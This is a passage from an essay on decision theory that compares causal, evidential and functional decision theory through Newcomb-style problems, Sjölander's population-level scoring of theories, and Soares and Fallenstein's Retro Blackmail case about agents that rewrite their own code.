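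A defender can compare the bomb to ransomware. Suppose criminals attack only companies they expect to pay. A company that always refuses will very rarely be attacked, so its policy leads to a loss in that rare case but protects it in all the others. This is a good reason to want the policy, but Schwarz would say it is no reason to follow it once the attack has happened. In his example, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. He finds it insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over such cases as an impasse, with neither side willing to give up its intuitions.

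MacAskill's bomb case tests whether the person should ignore her observations, so it is not really an objection to making an algorithm's output the decision node. The simulation is a physical effect of her decision rule, so updateless CDT also recommends the left box. Updateful FDT recommends the right box because it takes account of the bomb she can see.

Another of Schwarz's examples does test the logical arrows. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist, so under FDT he should have children. Under updateless CDT he should not, because his decision rule has no physical effect on what his father did.

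## Judging a decision rule by what adopting it causes

Defenders of FDT often appeal to results. They argue, for example, that refusing to pay ransoms must be the better rule because a company that never pays loses less over time than one that always pays. If results could rank decision theories, they might also settle the choice of causal graph and decision node, which CDT leaves open. The right choice would be the one that leads agents to do best.

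### Why one-boxers are rich

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gave the two-boxers' usual reply, that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Lewis found that one-boxers need not even concede that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good predictor could make rational people poor. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT rejects. If EDT rejected taking both boxes, two-boxers would find the million, so EDT would favour taking both. A parallel contradiction follows if EDT rejected taking one box. In a single choice of this kind, followers of EDT can therefore never foresee that their theory will make them poor, and they can consistently keep treating wealth as a sign of rationality. Lewis called the result a standoff.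 Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also holds that the argument from riches doesn't resolve the debate.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends two-boxers with a case without a predictor. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box of anyone who seems to have blue eyes, and nothing in anyone else's. A blue-eyed person who takes only the opaque box ends up far richer than a green-eyed person who takes both, but she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. She did well because of her opportunities, not her choice. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, whose brains have some feature that the predictor rewards.

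For Wells, wealth is a fair test only if everyone has the same opportunities, and CDT can win such a test. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying brings no extra benefit. A predictor has forecast which she will do and operates a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
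- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
- In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether the light is on.

The player can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

If the predictor is perfect, EDT recommends paying for the box whether the light is on or off. When the light is on, paying is conclusive evidence that the box contains the cheque, so paying is worth $3,000, compared with about $2,667 for taking the box for free. When the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. Players who look and then pay lose an average of $2,000. A follower of EDT who foresees this pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT, who has the same chance of finding the cheque, looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains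 $1,000 on average.

So results don't always favour EDT. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) reaches the same conclusion from the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT and EDT both tend to end up poor. Greene thinks causal reasoners who disagree about Newcomb's problem are imagining different experiments, much like the two randomised trials described earlier. An experiment on acts favours two-boxing, while an experiment on decision theories favours one-boxing if the predictor responds to the change of theory.

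One-boxers can use the experiment on decision theories to answer the case of the blue eyes. Changing someone's decision theory doesn't change the colour of her eyes, but it may change what the predictor finds in her brain. If it does, the full box is an effect of the theory, not an unfair advantage. Wells counts the contents of the box as a circumstance because the person's *present act* can't affect them. It's true that the act can't affect them, but this argument assumes that we should be comparing acts.

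### Imposing a decision theory on everyone

To define an experiment on decision theories precisely, Sjölander adds two variables to his structural equations: D, the decision theory an agent follows, and M, the agent's own model of the situation, which may be wrong. Each agent applies its theory's formula to its own model. In his versions of the EDT and CDT formulas, expected utility is an average over the population.

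Sjölander compares the theories by imagining a policy-maker who can impose one of them on a whole population, perhaps through education. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everyone followed d.

In his graph of Newcomb's problem, traits such as age and education influence both D and the forecast. An arrow also runs from D to the forecast, because the theory that people follow may affect their body language or brain activity. If the small prize is x and the large prize is z, theory d scores

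x · P(two boxes | do(D = d)) + z · (1 − P(forecast of two boxes | do(D = d)))

CDT leads everyone to take both boxes. EDT leads everyone to take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast. CDT's score then exceeds EDT's by x − zΔ, so CDT is the better theory to impose if

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age and education, imposing a theory doesn't change the forecast, and CDT is better by $1,000. If imposing CDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast from 0.01 to 0.99, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is better by $979,000. EDT is still better if Δ is only 0.002.

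We can't infer Δ from how accurate the predictor has been. Suppose that almost all economists take both boxes, almost all poets take one, and a predictor who asks only about people's occupations is right 99% of the time. If a policy-maker then converted everyone to EDT, the economists would take one box, but the predictor would still expect them to take both and leave their opaque boxes empty. Δ is therefore zero in this case. Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, similarly argue that a decision rule's past success is a reason to trust it only if the same mechanisms are still at work.

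One could also impose theories other than CDT and EDT. Sjölander considers theories that choose at random, taking both boxes with probability p. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p², for example, the best value of p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

### Personal decision theory

Under Sjölander's proposal, "personal decision theory", each agent should maximise the utility that it would get from an act, rather than the population's average. Suppose that 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and that the reverse is true of the other 40%. Followers of CDT, as he defines it, would all smoke if their models were correct, because smoking is better on average, and the population's average utility would be 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory would smoke only if smoking gave them the higher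 utility, so their average would be 1.

He proves that personal decision theory scores at least as high as any other theory if the model agents use to apply a theory is correct and the theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as EDT and any other theory that makes everyone act alike.

Requiring a correct model is very demanding in personal decision theory, because the agent must know exactly what each act would bring her. In Newcomb's problem, she must know what is in the opaque box. Unsurprisingly, an agent who knows this can't do better by following another theory. Many philosophers would say that CDT was always about the individual agent, whose probabilities should reflect everything she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some of them have read CDT that way, but he found no clear statement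 of this reading.

In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the agent's act doesn't change what is in them. But if D influences the forecast, following the theory also makes the opaque box more likely to be empty. The act doesn't cause this harm, so the other assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. If theories that recommend the same act affect the forecast equally, personal decision theory scores the same as CDT, and lower than EDT whenever Δ exceeds 0.001.

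Sjölander considers only agents that act independently of one another. With twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma, we would also have to specify how many people the policy-maker converts. If everyone follows EDT, both twins cooperate and get 2, and if everyone follows CDT, both defect and get 1. But if the policy-maker can convert only one twin and the other will cooperate regardless, the converted twin gets 3 by following CDT and 2 by following EDT. A government designing a school curriculum would care about the comparison for the whole population, but it is less clear why a person deciding what to do should.

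### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can change its own code can impose a decision theory on itself. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, observes that an AI that takes both boxes would rewrite itself to take one if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends this because rewriting the code before the predictor examines it causes the predictor to fill the box. For people, the nearest equivalent is a binding commitment. In his post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

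It would be convenient if agents that followed CDT simply repaired their own decision theory in this way, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that they would not. They imagine an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The original and the copy each have a chance to rewrite their code.
4. They play against each other.

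At step 1, CDT recommends rewriting the code so that the agent will cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so both will cooperate and get 2 instead of 1. At step 3, CDT recommends leaving the code alone, even though the agent's preferences are the same, because a change to one agent no longer causes a change in the other.

Soares and Fallenstein generalise this result. At any moment, CDT recommends switching to a procedure that always chooses the act that a causal calculation made at that moment would favour. An agent that switched would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that began after the switch, but still do badly in those that began earlier.

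Whether CDT recommends a self-modification depends on when the predictor's information about the agent was collected, not just on when the forecast is made. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Sunday and a predictor makes a forecast on Monday. If the predictor examines the agent's current code, the change affects the forecast, and CDT recommends it. If the predictor uses a copy made a year ago, Sunday's change can't affect that copy, so the change has no benefit according to CDT. Anyone who has kept the agent's original code can therefore present the agent with a Newcomb problem in which the prediction is based on code from before the change.

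### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with Retro Blackmail, a variant of the virus case described earlier, in which the agent must pay $100 million or lose $150 million. The blackmailer is now a researcher who has the agent's original source code. As before, she will release the virus only if she expects the agent to pay. After she obtains the code but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. She knows about this option and accounts for it in her forecast.

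She makes the forecast by working out what a copy with the original code would do, including whether the copy would install the patch. For the agent, the outcomes in millions of dollars are:

| | Copy installs the patch | Copy doesn't install it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent doesn't install it | 0 | −100 |

CDT never favours installing the patch, because the agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy's. If the copy installs it, the researcher doesn't release the virus, and the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the copy doesn't, she releases the virus, and an agent that can still pay loses $50 million less than one that can't. The copy reasons in the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects her $100 million. Having the chance to install the patch before she obtained the code wouldn't help the agent, because she obtains the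 original version.

The agent might pay to avoid the patch. If the agent assigns probability r to the copy not installing the patch, avoiding it is worth 50r million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein remark in a footnote that r could consistently be 1, "depending how the causal graph is constructed", and that the agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch. It would also pay the researcher, losing $149 million in total.

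They don't draw the graphs, but it is easy to see how the price could vary. One modeller might make the original code a common cause of both choices and treat what that code does as known, so that r is 1. Another might treat the copy's choice as an unknown event with a probability of one half, which lowers the most the agent would pay to $25 million. In a logical-causal model, an arrow leads from the agent's choice to the copy's. Installing the patch then leads to no loss and avoiding it to a loss of $100 million, so the agent would pay up to $100 million to *get* the patch. (If the researcher runs the code, an agent that might be the simulated run, and cares about the original's money, also has a causal reason to install it.)

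A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. Given that the researcher already has the original code, the patch would cause the agent to lose more if the virus came. The programmers, not the agent, could have prevented the blackmail by writing different code in the first place.

### Envying another agent's choice

This answer distinguishes what kind of agent it is good to be from which act is rational. James Joyce drew the same distinction in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist offers people $1,000. She has already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone she expected to refuse. Rachel accepts the $1,000 and ends up far poorer than Irene, who refuses it.

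Joyce allows Rachel to wish she were the type who refuses the $1,000, but he says she would then be wishing for "Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The psychologist had identified Rachel as someone who accepts, so $1,000 was the most she could get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational.

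Yudkowsky finds Rachel's position absurd. He argues that it makes sense to envy someone's genes if a predictor rewards genes, but this predictor rewards the choice it expects, whatever reasoning leads to it. If Rachel envies Irene's choice, she should make the same one. Greene agrees that the predictor isn't rewarding irrationality as such, since the prize depends on whether it forecasts one-boxing, not on whether it judges one-boxing to be rational.

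That describes the prize fairly, but it doesn't refute Rachel. When she imagines refusing the $1,000, the result depends on whether her type changes with her choice. If it does, she imagines a million dollars in the account. If it stays fixed, she imagines an empty account and the loss of $1,000. Yudkowsky's advice assumes that her type changes and Joyce's assumes that it stays fixed, so both have chosen a causal graph before they compare anyone's wealth.

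Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably ask which decision rule would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. He points out that the answer depends on the environment, because someone might punish agents that use FDT and reward those that use CDT. Greene would exclude such cases by requiring that an agent's theory affect its rewards only through what the theory leads it to do. Schwarz doubts that any neutral standard of this kind will always favour FDT.

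An engineer could also change what agents want instead of how they decide. If each twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 when the other cooperates and 3 when the other defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 respectively. CDT agents with these values therefore cooperate. Their success is evidence about how to build agents, but not about whether selfish twins should cooperate.

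*Decision Theory Anti-realism* cites the variety of possible tests as evidence that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. CDT does better if we imagine a miracle that overrides an agent's programming at the moment of choice, while EDT does better if we compare the people who in fact make each choice. We could also imagine the miracle happening when someone writes the agent's program, or ask which programmers produce the most successful agents. The post concludes that once we have specified what we want to know, there is nothing left to dispute. That goes too far, because people can still disagree about which of these questions someone facing Newcomb's problem ought to ask.

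Sjölander's measure does help with one part of the graph. Whether an agent's decision theory influences the forecast is a factual matter, and a trial that assigned theories before the predictor examined anyone could estimate Δ. But the measure assumes that the decision theory is the variable to change, and it doesn't determine when to change it or in how many agents. In Retro Blackmail, programmers who use CDT would build the patch into the original code, because this would cause the copy to refuse as well. An agent they had shipped without the patch might pay $49 million to avoid it, and both decisions would be correct under the same graph of physical causes.
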